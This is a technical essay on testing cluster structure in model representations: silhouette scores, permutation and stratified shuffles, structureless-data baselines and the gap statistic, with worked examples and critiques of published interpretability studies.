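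The solution is to shuffle labels between whole prompts and give every token its prompt's new label. Winkler and colleagues call this whole-block exchangeability. They require all blocks, which here are prompts, to be the same size, so each prompt should contribute the same number of tokens. The number of possible shuffles depends on the number of prompts. Six prompts with 200 tokens each provide 1,200 points, but there are only ten ways to divide six prompts into two topics of three, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1.

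In *Multi-level block permutation*, Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of ignoring such dependence. They simulated data from families, in which relatives resemble one another. Free shuffling produced too many false positives when both the measurements and the variable being tested were similar within families. Shuffles that preserved the family structure kept the false positive rate at 5%, but slightly reduced the power to detect real effects. In real brain scans, free shuffling linked four small regions to height, weight or body mass index, but none of these links was significant when the shuffles preserved family structure. Tokens are an extreme case of the same problem, because all the tokens in a prompt have the same topic label.

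Prompts can also depend on one another, for example if a researcher writes several versions of each. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained linear classifiers on the representations of 144 prompts derived from 18 scenarios. The classifiers predicted how a piece of evidence bears on a question, using four labels such as "favours" and "challenges". Prompts from the same scenario could have different labels, so Kong and Li could not swap a single label between scenarios. In each of 1,000 shuffles, they instead randomly renamed the labels for each scenario, using the same renaming for all of its prompts. The classifiers for all three models they studied still beat this baseline on a separate set of prompts, with accuracies of about 65%.

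Repeated subsamples raise a similar problem. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points from each set of 250. Treating the subsamples as independent observations greatly exaggerated the significance of their results, so they averaged across subsamples before testing. Similarly, scoring many subsamples of a large token dataset shows how precise the score is but doesn't add evidence about the labels.

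### Known nuisance variables

Labels may match the geometry only because they are associated with something else, such as language or length. If the researcher has recorded this nuisance variable, they can account for it by shuffling the labels within strata, which are subsets of the data where the variable is constant.

Suppose half of the 600 prompts are in French, including most of the law prompts and few of the football prompts. If the model's representations separate French from English, the topic labels will partly match that separation. An ordinary shuffle breaks the association between topic and language, so the real labels could beat the baseline because of language alone. The researcher can instead shuffle the topic labels separately within each language. Each shuffle then has as many French law prompts as the real data, so the baseline includes language's contribution to the score.

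In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) compared retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from much earlier in a text, with other heads on a measure of weight size. The difference was similar in two models, at 0.47 standard deviations in LLaMA-2 and 0.50 in OLMo-2. Because heads in the same layer are not independent, Bayram shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" only within each layer. This test gave a p-value of 0.43 for LLaMA-2 and 0.0001 for OLMo-2. The whole difference in LLaMA-2 could therefore come from which layers contain the retrieval heads.

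Haklay and colleagues could also have stratified their random groupings by token position. Their systems grouped heads separately for each position, but the random groupings described in the paper matched only the group sizes. If heads at the same position tend to behave alike, part of the systems' advantage over chance may come from position. Shuffling heads only within each position would remove that part.

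Shuffling labels within strata works only if the labels vary within those strata. If each topic comes from its own website, shuffling within websites changes nothing, and the researcher has to collect more data.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes a similar point about tests of whether a model saw certain texts during training. If the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones, or come from a different source, they also differ in topic and style. A probe can then tell the two sets apart without detecting any trace of training. Braun requires that someone reading only the texts could do no better than chance at sorting them. Of Braun's methods, only randomly assigning texts to the two sets before training meets this requirement exactly.

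For a nuisance variable with many values, such as length, the researcher can shuffle the labels within bands of similar length. The researcher can also estimate the variable's effect and subtract it, but the estimate has its own error. Braun subtracted an estimated baseline to correct for differences between two sets of texts and held it fixed during the shuffles, which gave p = 0.0075. Including the uncertainty in that baseline raised the p-value to 0.0745, and Braun drew no conclusion from the result.

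### Only for labels fixed in advance

The label permutation test is valid only for external labels. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025) applied it to clusters found in student records. The clusters scored 0.318, while 100 shuffles averaged -0.122. The reported p-value of 0.0099 is the lowest that 100 shuffles can give. But an algorithm that fits its clusters to the points will beat shuffled labels even when the data has no groups, so the result is not evidence of real groups.

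External labels are no longer independent of the points if the researcher adjusts them after seeing the scores. Merging two topics that overlap, dropping prompts that fit badly, and trying five sets of labels and reporting the best all fit the labels to the points. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the labels and exclusions beforehand. If the choice follows a definite rule, such as keeping the best of five sets, the researcher can instead apply the same rule in every shuffle and compare the real best score with the shuffled best scores. The groupings by Haklay and colleagues' systems count as external because the systems used descriptions of the heads, not the swap distances that determined the score.

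## Why distinct classes can score below random labels

A silhouette score depends on distances, which add up the differences in every coordinate. A linear probe can instead give most of its weight to the few directions that distinguish the classes. It may therefore predict a label almost perfectly when that label's silhouette score is near 0 or below the score for shuffled labels. This can happen when classes differ only slightly in a space with many dimensions, when one class is much more spread out than another, when classes have irregular shapes, or when something other than the label accounts for most of the distance between points.

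### A small difference in many dimensions

Suppose two classes of equal size lie in 768 dimensions, the vector length of the smallest GPT-2 model. Within each class, every coordinate varies independently around the class centre with a variance of 1, and the two centres are 6 apart.

Along the line through the centres, each class forms a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the peaks are 6 apart. A linear rule with its boundary halfway between the peaks is 3 standard deviations from each. Only 0.13% of each class falls on the wrong side of the boundary, so the rule is right 99.9% of the time.

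The silhouette score for the same two classes works out as follows:

1. Two points from the same class differ in each coordinate by an amount with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Over 768 coordinates, their squared distance averages 1,536, so a is about √1,536 = 39.2.
2. Two points from different classes have the same random differences, plus the squared distance between the centres, which is 36. Their squared distance averages 1,572, so b is about √1,572 = 39.6.
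3. The score is (b − a)/b, or about 0.01.

Taking the square root of an average is accurate enough here because the distances vary little, with a standard deviation of about 1.

Almost all of each distance comes from the 767 directions in which the classes don't differ. The centres would need to be about 35 apart for a score of 0.25 and about 68 apart for 0.5, although a linear rule makes almost no errors when they are 6 apart.

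This score of 0.01 is low but above the random baseline. With 300 points in each class, shuffled labels would score within about 0.001 of 0, so 0.01 would easily pass a label permutation test. But a researcher who applied the usual cut-offs would report "no substantial structure" for classes that barely overlap.

### Unequal spread

A score can fall below the baseline when one class is much more diffuse than the other. Suppose the diffuse class has 900 points in 100 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every coordinate. The tight class has 100 points with negligible distances between them, and it lies 5 away from the centre of the diffuse class.

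1. Two diffuse points have an average squared distance of 2 × 100 = 200, so a is about 14.1 for a diffuse point.
2. Between a diffuse point and a tight one, only the diffuse point varies. The average squared distance is 100 + 5² = 125, so b is about 11.2.
3. A diffuse point therefore scores (11.2 − 14.1)/14.1 = −0.21.
4. For a tight point, a is almost 0 and b is about 11.2, so it scores almost 1.
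5. The average over all points is 0.9 × (−0.21) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.09.

Shuffled labels average about 0, because there are only two groups, and with 1,000 points they vary by only about 0.01. The correct labels therefore score lower than practically every shuffle. Yet a linear rule with its boundary 4 away from the diffuse centre, towards the tight class, would misclassify only about 3 in 100,000 diffuse points and none of the tight ones. (Averaging within each class first would make the score positive.)

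The diffuse points form a shell around their centre, each about 10 away from it. Any two lie in nearly perpendicular directions from the centre, so they are about 10 × √2 ≈ 14.1 apart. The tight class sits inside the shell, closer to most diffuse points than those points are to one another. Prompts written from a single template might form such a tight class among freely written prompts.

More data doesn't change these averages, and it doesn't help much with nearest neighbours either. *Cursive* (Chen, 2026) explains why for samples that form an inner and an outer layer. For points in the outer layer to have close neighbours there, the layer would need on the order of 10 billion points in 30 dimensions, and 10 billion times as many in 65.

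*On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (Ghosh, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in high dimensions, points in the diffuse class lie closer to the tight class than to each other exactly when the squared distance between the centres is less than the difference between the classes' total variances. In the example, the squared distance is 25 and the difference in variances is 100, so the centres would have to be more than 10 apart for diffuse points to score above 0.

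Ghosh and colleagues also measured how this affects a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new point the label of the closest labelled point. In one simulation, the second class had twice the standard deviation of the first, and its centre was shifted by 1 in every coordinate. As the number of dimensions grew to 1,000, the best possible error rate approached 0, but the classifier's error rate approached 50% because it assigned the whole second class to the first.

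They corrected this by subtracting half of a class's average internal distance from each distance to that class. In the worked example, a diffuse point's distance to its own class becomes 14.1 − 7.1 = 7.0, while its distance to the tight class stays at 11.2. The corrected classifier performed very well in high dimensions, so the distances contained enough information to tell the classes apart.

Statistical tests can fail in the same way. *On high-dimensional modifications of some graph-based two-sample tests* (Sarkar, Biswas and Ghosh, 2018) reports that when classes differ mainly in spread, some tests based on Euclidean distance detect the difference less often than their nominal false positive rate.

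### Awkward shapes

The silhouette score uses a point's average distance to a whole class, which is a poor guide to membership when the class curves around another or has several parts. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives nested rings as a classic example. Suppose points lie at equal density around three concentric circles with radii 1, 2 and 3. Two random points on a circle of radius r are 4r/π, or about 1.27r, apart on average.

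| Ring | Share of points | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 1 | 1/6 | 1.27 | 2.13 | 0.40 |
| Radius 2 | 1/3 | 2.55 | 2.13 | -0.16 |
| Radius 3 | 1/2 | 3.82 | 3.08 | -0.19 |

The average silhouette score is -0.08. With 600 points, shuffled labels would average about -0.02, so the correct labels score below chance even though clear gaps separate the rings. A point on the outer ring is farther on average from the rest of its own ring, much of which lies across the centre, than from the innermost ring. Each point's distance from the centre identifies its ring without error. However, no straight line in the plane can separate the rings, so a linear probe with only these two coordinates would fail too.

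A class can also lie on both sides of another. Suppose very negative reviews are at -10 on a line, neutral ones at 0 and very positive ones at 10, and the labels are "emotional" and "neutral". For any emotional review, half of the emotional reviews are close and half are 20 away, so a is 10. The neutral reviews are also 10 away, so every emotional review scores 0, although the three groups are tight and far apart.

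A class made of several distant groups can score worse. Suppose "sport" consists of five equal, tight groups, such as football and sailing, each 10 away from the other four. For a sport prompt, the mean distance to the rest of its class is a = (4/5) × 10 = 8. Suppose a second class is a single tight group at the center of the five, shifted by 2 in a direction along which the sport groups don't differ. It is about 6.6 from each sport group, so b is 6.6 and every sport prompt scores about (6.6 − 8)/8 = −0.17. Yet a linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly along the shifted direction.

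The effect can also make the wrong partition score higher than the right one. Teng and colleagues note that when two classes form interlocking crescents, cutting each crescent into shorter arcs raises the score. In *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data*, two simulated pairs of classes had similar silhouette scores, although the pair with an elongated class was visibly better separated than the pair of rounder classes.

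External labels are especially likely to have such shapes because people choose them for their meaning. *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* makes this point about cell types in biology, where researchers often use the score to judge how well a method preserves known types.

### Labels that cut across the main variation

A label may account for only a small part of the differences between points. Suppose a researcher labels English and Swahili prompts as harmful or benign, which gives four equal groups. The two languages are 10 apart, harmful and benign prompts in the same language are 2 apart, and points within a group are 4 apart on average. If these differences lie in unrelated directions, their squares add:

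- Two prompts that differ only in harmfulness are √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 apart.
- Two prompts that differ only in language are √(4² + 10²) = 10.8 apart.
- Two prompts that differ in both are √(4² + 2² + 10²) = 11.0 apart.

With the language labels, a is the average of 4 and 4.5, b is the average of 10.8 and 11.0, and the score is 0.61. With the harmfulness labels, a is the average of 4 and 10.8, b is the average of 4.5 and 11.0, and the score is 0.04. If the variation within each group spreads evenly over 768 dimensions, the harmful and benign centres are still about 20 standard deviations apart along the line between them. A linear probe would make almost no errors on either label.

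*LASA* describes a similar arrangement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using t-SNE, a method similar to UMAP for plotting high-dimensional points. Near the model's input and output, English and Swahili prompts are far apart, and a visible boundary separates harmful from benign prompts within each language. In the middle layers, harmful prompts in the two languages lie together, and so do benign prompts.

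The paper measures this change with two silhouette scores at each layer, one for language labels and one for labels that group all translations of a query. The language score starts high, falls in the middle layers and rises again towards the output, while the query score does the opposite. The query score exceeds the language score by the most at layer 14 of 32. Across the seven models tested, the layer with the largest gap lies between 44% and 68% of the way through the network.

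Both scores use the same points and distances, but the two sets of labels have different baselines, and *LASA* compares the scores with each other rather than with scores for shuffled labels. Suppose each query appears in ten languages, points in different languages are always 10 apart, and any two queries in the same language are 4 apart. The vectors contain nothing that links a query to its translations. If the points are grouped by query, the other nine points in a point's own group are its translations, all 10 away, so a is 10. Every other group has nine points that are 10 away and one, in the same language, that is 4 away, so b is 9.4 and the score is −0.06.

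If the languages then moved together until all distances were equal, the score would rise to 0, even though translations of a query would still be no closer to each other than to unrelated queries. So part of the rise in the query score towards the middle layers could reflect weaker separation by language. Shuffling the query labels within each language, separately at every layer, would show how much of the rise comes from this.

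Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that the middle layers are important, without using silhouette scores. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect harmful queries from one layer's vectors, then trained the model to respond according to the classifier's output. Harmful requests succeeded 2.8% of the time when the classifier used layer 14 and 8.0% when it used the last layer.

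### Separable and clustered

Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide all the points of one from all the points of the other. *Sparsity-Probe* (2021) defines this as two sets whose convex hulls don't intersect. The convex hull of a set is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its points. The classes don't have to be compact or have a wide gap between them, so even the two halves of a continuous cloud are linearly separable.

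Researchers sometimes use "separable" and "clusters" together. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied how 11 language models represent abstracts of scientific papers from six fields. Linear classifiers could separate most pairs of fields perfectly, especially near the last layers. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Most other pairs stayed highly separable when the researchers masked about half of the specialised vocabulary. The paper calls the fields "linearly separable clusters", but classifier accuracy supports only the claim that they are separable.

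Perfect separation should also be compared with a baseline. A linear boundary can usually fit any labels when there are no more points than dimensions, so Saglam and colleagues excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts. Random labels usually remain separable until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. For their largest model, which has 5,120 dimensions, a pair of fields with fewer than about 10,000 abstracts in total could therefore be separable by chance. Measuring accuracy on new inputs avoids this problem, because a boundary that fits random labels won't predict the labels of new inputs.

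In practice, the two properties often go together. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) compared subsets of a large image collection in the representations of one vision model, iBOT. Subsets with higher silhouette scores also had higher probe accuracy, with an R² above 0.98, but this doesn't show that any particular score is too low for a probe to succeed.

Training can produce this association. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) show that the ideal arrangement for a linear classifier collapses each class to a single point, which also gives the highest silhouette score. When they directly adjusted existing word and sentence vectors to improve classification, silhouette scores rose during 1,000 updates on each of four tasks, including sentiment and parts of speech.

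This result applies to labels that the vectors were trained to predict, so a low score for those labels would be surprising and worth investigating. Training a language model to predict the next token creates no comparable pressure to map all prompts about law to one point, so a low score for topic labels is much less surprising.

### Negative scores in network-traffic models

*Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues, 2025) reports some strongly negative scores from a study of four models trained on internet traffic. Engineers hope to use these models' representations for tasks such as identifying apps or detecting attacks. Each point represents one flow, a single exchange of data between two devices. One dataset, Crossmarket, contains about 66,000 flows from 215 Android apps, and the other, CIC-IDS2017, contains normal traffic and attacks.

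| Dataset | YaTC | ET-BERT | netFound | NetMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossmarket | -0.14 | -0.06 | -0.36 | -0.50 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | -0.02 | 0.10 | -0.01 | -0.01 |

Beltiukov and colleagues conclude that the models group flows by patterns that differ from the dataset's labels, which is a reasonable reading of negative scores. They also conclude that the representations might not contain enough information for the tasks, so the models might need further training. The scores alone don't support this second conclusion.

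The paper reports no shuffled-label baseline. For 215 equal groups of about 307 flows, the earlier formula gives a baseline of about −0.16c, where c is the standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean. If c is 0.5, the baseline is about −0.08, and unequal groups would lower it, perhaps considerably. ET-BERT's score of −0.06 may therefore be no worse than chance. NetMamba's −0.50 is probably below chance, but confirming this would require shuffling the real labels.

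Unequal spread between two spherical classes can't explain a score of -0.50, because points in the more diffuse class score -0.29 at worst. An app could score -0.50 if it has several kinds of traffic that are far apart from each other, and each kind lies close to the traffic of some other app.

A probe result elsewhere in the paper contradicts the second conclusion for this same model and dataset. The researchers trained a single linear layer on NetMamba's representations of Crossmarket, without changing the model. When they applied a fixed transformation that removes correlations between coordinates and trained the layer again, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose by 0.35.

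The paper reports only the gain, but an F1 score can't be negative, so the second classifier must have reached at least 0.35. Random guessing among 215 equally common apps would give about 0.005. A fixed transformation can't add information about the labels, so the information the classifier used was already in the original representations. The silhouette score of -0.50 is therefore no evidence that this information is missing, though the representations may not contain enough of it for practical use, and further training might still help.

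The paper's other probes also show that overall similarity can reveal little. Beltiukov and colleagues generated sets of about 100 flows under different network conditions. Changing how routers manage their queues had only a modest effect on the average similarity between netFound's vectors, but a linear probe detected the change with an F1 score of 0.93.

### What a score below the baseline refutes

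*Deep Clustering Using the Soft Silhouette Score* (2024) states that the silhouette score assumes good clusters are compact and well separated. A score at or below the baseline therefore means that the labelled classes, taken together, don't form such clusters at that layer and with that distance. An individual class may still be very tight, and classes may still have clear gaps between them, as the rings do.

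A score below the baseline also doesn't show that the labels are unrelated to the representations, because unrelated labels would score about the same as shuffled ones. If a valid shuffle almost never produces a score as low as the real one, the labels must be related to the positions of the points, though not by forming compact clusters. A one-sided permutation test that counts only shuffled scores at least as high as the real one will miss this. In the example with unequal spread, that test gives a p-value close to 1, while a test for unusually low scores gives a very small one.

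To find out whether a classifier can read the label from a model's representations, a researcher has to train one and test it on new inputs. High accuracy supports the claim that the representations contain information about the label, but not the claim that the classes form compact groups. If a paper predicts that topics form tight clusters, reports a silhouette score of -0.09 and then cites a probe with 99.9% accuracy, it has replaced its original claim with a different one.

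A monitor that uses a linear classifier on the representations could separate the tight class from the diffuse one almost perfectly, but a tool that looks up the nearest stored example would assign roughly 70% of the diffuse points to the wrong class.

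## How to test clusters found by an algorithm

A clustering algorithm groups points by their positions, so its clusters almost always have a higher silhouette score than shuffled labels, even when the data has no groups. A fair test compares that score with the scores of clusters that the same algorithm finds in artificial data without groups.

### A line cut in half

Suppose points lie evenly along a line, with no gaps anywhere. K-means with k = 2 cuts the line in the middle. If each half has length 1, and x is a point's distance from the outer end of its half, the silhouette score works out as follows:

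1. The mean distance from the point to the rest of its own half is a = (x² + (1 − x)²)/2.
2. The centre of the other half is 1.5 − x away, so b = 1.5 − x.
3. The silhouette value is (b − a)/b = (1 − x²)/(1.5 − x). It is 0.67 at the outer ends of the line and 0 at the cut.
4. The average over all x from 0 to 1 is 2(1 − 0.625 ln 3), or about 0.63.

This score counts as "reasonable structure" under the usual cut-offs. Trying other values of k doesn't reveal the mistake, because three equal pieces score 0.59, ten score 0.54, and no number of pieces scores below 0.51. A researcher who picks the k with the highest score would report two clusters.

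Shuffled labels for two groups have an average silhouette score of about 0. With 100 points on the line, the two halves would score higher than all 999 shuffles, for a p-value of 0.001. This is strong evidence that the labels are related to the points' positions, but that was already known because K-means calculated the labels from those positions.

### K-means on a single cloud

Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran K-means on several simulated datasets, each with 2,000 points and six variables. They tried values of k from about 2 to 10 and used the silhouette score to choose among them.

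In one dataset, the six variables were independent and normally distributed, so the points formed a single round cloud. The best silhouette score was about 0.115, at k = 7. This is low, but the formula for random labels gives only about -0.02 for seven groups of that size, so the clusters would easily pass a label permutation test.

In another dataset, the variables were correlated, which stretched the cloud of points in one direction. K-means split the cloud across the middle into two clusters, which scored slightly above 0.26. A version of K-means that compares directions instead of positions also produced two clusters, which scored 0.46 using cosine distance. For comparison, a dataset with five well-separated groups scored 0.82 at the correct k.

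Pinto and colleagues then analysed the answers of 8,360 university students to six questionnaires, mostly about kinds of anxiety. The best k-means result again had two clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.31. One cluster had lower averages than the other on all six questionnaires. They interpret this as a gradient of severity, not two types of student. The resemblance to the stretched cloud supports this interpretation, but a proper test would need simulated clouds with the same correlations as the questionnaire scores.

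### Clusters of mathematical solutions

Goudarzi and colleagues, who argue that language models organise mathematical work by method of solution more than by topic, tested their clusters against random partitions. They gave eight models 3,800 problems from five collections. Each model solved each problem, then processed the problem and its solution again while the researchers recorded three numbers for each component of the network. Two were measures of the average size of the component's activations. The third was that size multiplied by a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions were to the component's weights.

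They analysed every combination of model and collection separately, which made 40 analyses. Each one had the same steps:

1. Scale every vector to length 1.
2. Reduce the vectors to 20 dimensions, keeping the directions that account for most of their size.
3. Scale the shorter vectors to length 1 again.
4. Run K-means for every k from 5 to 12 and keep the k with the highest silhouette score.

This produced 225 clusters. The silhouette scores ranged from 0.123 to 0.323 and averaged 0.204. For each analysis, the researchers also scored 200 random partitions with the same cluster sizes. In all 40 analyses, the real clusters scored higher than every random partition, so every p-value was 1/201, the lowest possible with 200 partitions.

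Goudarzi and colleagues conclude from this that the clusters are real, but K-means would almost certainly beat random partitions in all 40 analyses even if each dataset were one continuous cloud. The stretched cloud in the simulations scored higher than all 32 analyses outside the DeepMind Mathematics collection. The comparison is loose, because the numbers of clusters and dimensions differ, but it shows that scores of this size can occur without groups. The vectors probably form stretched clouds, because two of the three numbers for each component measure the size of the same activations.

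The choice of k, the number of clusters, is another reason for doubt. In all eight analyses of one collection of competition problems, the silhouette score was highest at k = 5, the smallest value allowed. Fewer clusters might have scored even higher, as happens when an algorithm divides an elongated cloud of points.

The researchers also ran the same steps on the words of the solutions instead of the activations. These clusters passed the random-partition test in all 40 analyses too, but in 82% of them, more than 70% of the solutions came from a single topic, compared with 37% of the clusters based on activations. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of which kind of structure is present.

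The other two tests in the paper are more informative. In the judge test, two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, read the five solutions closest to the centre of each cluster. A cluster passed if at least four of the five shared a specific approach, not just the same topic label. As a control, the judges also read sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same analysis.

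| Judge | Clusters that passed | Control sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 11.2% |

This is good evidence that solutions with similar internal activity tend to share an approach. It doesn't show that there are gaps between the clusters, because neighbouring points in a continuous cloud could also share an approach. A stricter control would use five neighbouring solutions from the border between two clusters.

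In the prompting test, the researchers took 50 problems and asked each model to solve them by different methods. They also reworded each problem twice without asking for a method. They then clustered the new solutions. Among problems with several requested methods, 60% to 96% had solutions in at least two clusters, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of the reworded problems stayed in the same cluster as the original. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, only 48% did, so this model failed the test.

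The percentage of problems that shift when the requested method changes is not directly comparable to the percentage that change cluster when reworded. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its method prompts, typically two or three in total, land in different clusters. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, 28% of reworded problems changed cluster. If method prompts changed cluster independently at the same rate, about 40% to 63% of problems would count as shifted, and 64% did. In Ministral-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gives 30% to 45%, but 94% shifted. The requested method clearly affects the internal activity of some models, but for others the evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest.

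The argument that internal activity varies with the solution method therefore depends on the judge and prompting tests, but none of the three tests shows that the solutions form separate groups.

### Shuffling the data but keeping the labels

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) shuffled the data instead of the labels. The points are 1,253 test questions. Each question's vector mainly records which of 18 language models answered it correctly, with a small contribution from the question's text. UMAP reduced the vectors to 30 dimensions, and HDBSCAN found 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119. A rerun gave 23 clusters and a score of 0.140, which the test used as the observed score.

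Saban shuffled each model's results among the questions 1,000 times. This preserved each model's overall pass rate but removed the tendency of models to fail on the same questions. Saban kept the clusters from the original data and recalculated only the score after each shuffle. The shuffled scores averaged -0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and none reached 0.140.

The problem is the same as with shuffled labels. HDBSCAN had fitted the clusters to the original data, so after the shuffle they were unrelated to the points. Unrelated labels normally have an average score below 0 when there are many groups. If HDBSCAN had clustered each shuffled dataset afresh, the new clusters would have fitted that dataset and probably scored much higher, but it is unknown whether they would have reached 0.140.

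The test is valid only if it reruns UMAP and HDBSCAN. Saban kept the clusters fixed because 1,000 reruns would have used most of the computing budget, and expected the conclusion to be the same. If the budget is limited, 99 full reruns are better than 1,000 partial ones and can still give a p-value as low as 0.01.

The clusters may be useful even if the test gives little evidence about whether they are separate, because a useful way to divide up questions doesn't need gaps between the groups. Saban built the clusters without one of the models and then used them to choose 50 questions for that model. The model's results on those questions ranked its weaknesses across the clusters more accurately than its results on 50 random questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 instead of 0.34.

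### The structureless-data baseline

The valid procedure treats the whole analysis as one unit and repeats all of it on data without groups:

1. Run the full analysis on the real data, including any scaling, dimension reduction and choice of k, and record the final silhouette score.
2. Generate an artificial dataset with the same number of points and dimensions but no groups.
3. Run the full analysis on it, letting the algorithm find new clusters and choose a new k, and record the score.
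4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Calculate the p-value as in a label permutation test, counting the artificial datasets that scored at least as high as the real one.

For the line cut in half, each artificial dataset would be another set of points spread evenly along a line. K-means would cut each one near the middle, giving a silhouette score of about 0.63, so the real data's score would be unremarkable.

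Step 3 has to include the choice of k because the highest of several scores is partly high by luck. If the researcher tried every k from 5 to 12 on the real data and kept the best score, they need to do the same on the artificial data. The same applies to any other setting the researcher chose by looking at the score, such as the minimum cluster size in HDBSCAN.

Hennig and Lin use a variant that calculates a separate p-value for each k, averages the p-values over all k, and compares this average with the averages for the artificial datasets. They also use the artificial scores to choose k. For each k, they subtract the mean artificial score from the real score and divide by the standard deviation of the artificial scores, then pick the k with the largest result. This corrects for the fact that some values of k score higher than others even without groups. They recommend plotting the real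 and artificial scores against k, since the plot often makes the answer obvious.

Resampling the real data, which means drawing points from it at random with replacement, is a common way to measure uncertainty. It can't replace the artificial datasets because, as Hennig and Lin point out, the resampled datasets contain the same clusters as the original.

### Choosing the structureless data

The difficult step is generating the artificial data, because a dataset can lack groups in many ways. There are three common choices:

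| Artificial data | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Gaussian | The average and variance of each column, and the correlations between columns | Skew, long tails and repeated values such as zeros |
| Independently permuted columns | The exact values in each column | All relations between columns |
| Uniform box | The approximate range of each column | The shape of each column's distribution and, unless the box is rotated, all correlations |

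Each column holds one coordinate for all the points. If the artificial data lacks a property of the real data that raises the silhouette score, the real data can score higher even if it has no groups.

For example, a stretched cloud with no clusters scored 0.26 in simulations by Pinto and colleagues. Permuting its columns independently would remove the correlations and leave a round cloud like their other dataset, which scored only about 0.115, so the test would wrongly report clusters. A matched Gaussian would reproduce the stretched cloud and score about 0.26, so the real score would not stand out. However, the matched Gaussian fails when the columns are uncorrelated and either heavily skewed or full of zeros.

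Comparing real data with data whose columns have been permuted can also hide real groups. Suppose half the points have a value near 0 in one column and the other half have a value near 10. Permuting the column moves these values to different points but leaves two groups, so the artificial data may score as high as the real data.

A researcher can also make a random baseline that keeps, at least approximately, both the correlations between columns and the shape of each column. To do this, the researcher generates a matched Gaussian dataset, then replaces the smallest artificial value in each column with the smallest real value, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. This is a more demanding comparison for model representations, whose coordinates are usually correlated and not always bell-shaped. But like permuted columns, it can retain groups that are visible in a single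 column.

Hennig and Lin argue that every dataset needs its own artificial data, designed to keep all the structure that the researcher would not call clustering. For example, their model for patients' daily methadone doses keeps the similarity between doses on successive days. Designing such a model requires judgement, and the p-value can still be too small if another model without groups also fits the data but produces higher scores.

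A non-significant result is therefore easier to interpret than a significant one. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) notes that a non-significant result clearly means the data gives no evidence of clustering. A significant result is convincing only if the artificial data is about as realistic as data without clusters can be, because an unrealistic model is easy to reject and rejecting it gives little evidence of clustering.

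### The gap statistic

The gap statistic is an older and widely used way to compare clusters with structureless data. *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set* (Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie, 2001) proposed it for choosing k, the number of clusters. It measures how tight the clusters are and, unlike the silhouette score, doesn't use the distance to the nearest other cluster.

Let W_k be the sum of squared distances from all points to the centres of their clusters when the algorithm finds k clusters. W_k falls as k rises, with or without groups, because more centres mean shorter distances. The gap statistic measures how far W_k is below its expected value for structureless data:

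Gap(k) = E*[log W_k*] − log W_k

Here W_k* is the same sum for an artificial dataset, and E* is the average over B artificial datasets. The rule is to choose the smallest k for which

Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s_(k+1)

where s_k is the standard deviation of log W_k* across the artificial datasets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B). In other words, the researcher stops adding clusters when one more no longer improves the gap by more than the simulation error.

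Cutting an evenly filled line in half divides W by 4, so log W falls by 1.39. The artificial data is also evenly spread, so its log W falls by about the same amount. The gap therefore doesn't grow, and the rule gives k = 1. The silhouette score can't give k = 1 because it needs at least two groups.

Now suppose the points form two evenly filled segments of length 1 whose centres are 10 apart. Going from one cluster to two reduces W from about 25.1 to 0.083 per point, so log W falls by 5.7. For the artificial data, log W still falls by only 1.39, so the gap grows by 4.3. Adding a third cluster reduces the gap, so the rule gives k = 2.

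The artificial data usually comes from a uniform distribution over a box. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the standard function in R first rotates the data so that the box lines up with the data's main directions of variation. Unlike the 2001 proposal, the function by default sums plain distances instead of squared ones, and it uses a different default rule for choosing k. A paper that reports a gap statistic should therefore state the settings.

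The gap statistic can fail to separate two clusters when one is much smaller than the other. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated 1,530 points in two round groups whose centres were 5 standard deviations apart. The gap statistic found both groups only when the larger one had less than about six times as many points as the smaller one.

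Mohajer and colleagues also simulated two groups of 50 points, one spread out in every dimension and the other along only one dimension. In two dimensions, the gap statistic correctly chose two clusters. In 100 dimensions, the average gap kept growing with the number of clusters, k, so there was no clear k to choose. They attribute this to distances becoming nearly equal in many dimensions. Leaving the logarithm out of the statistic helped in this case, but made it worse at finding overlapping groups and groups of unequal size. Model representations often have thousands of dimensions, so a large k from the gap statistic is weak evidence of many groups.

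### Testing whether two found clusters differ

After finding clusters, researchers often test whether the clusters' averages differ. An ordinary test is invalid for the same reason shuffled labels are: the algorithm has already separated high values from low ones. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this on 2,000 simulated datasets, each a single round cloud of 100 points. They divided each cloud into three clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups, then tested whether two of the clusters had different means. The ordinary test produced far too many false positives.

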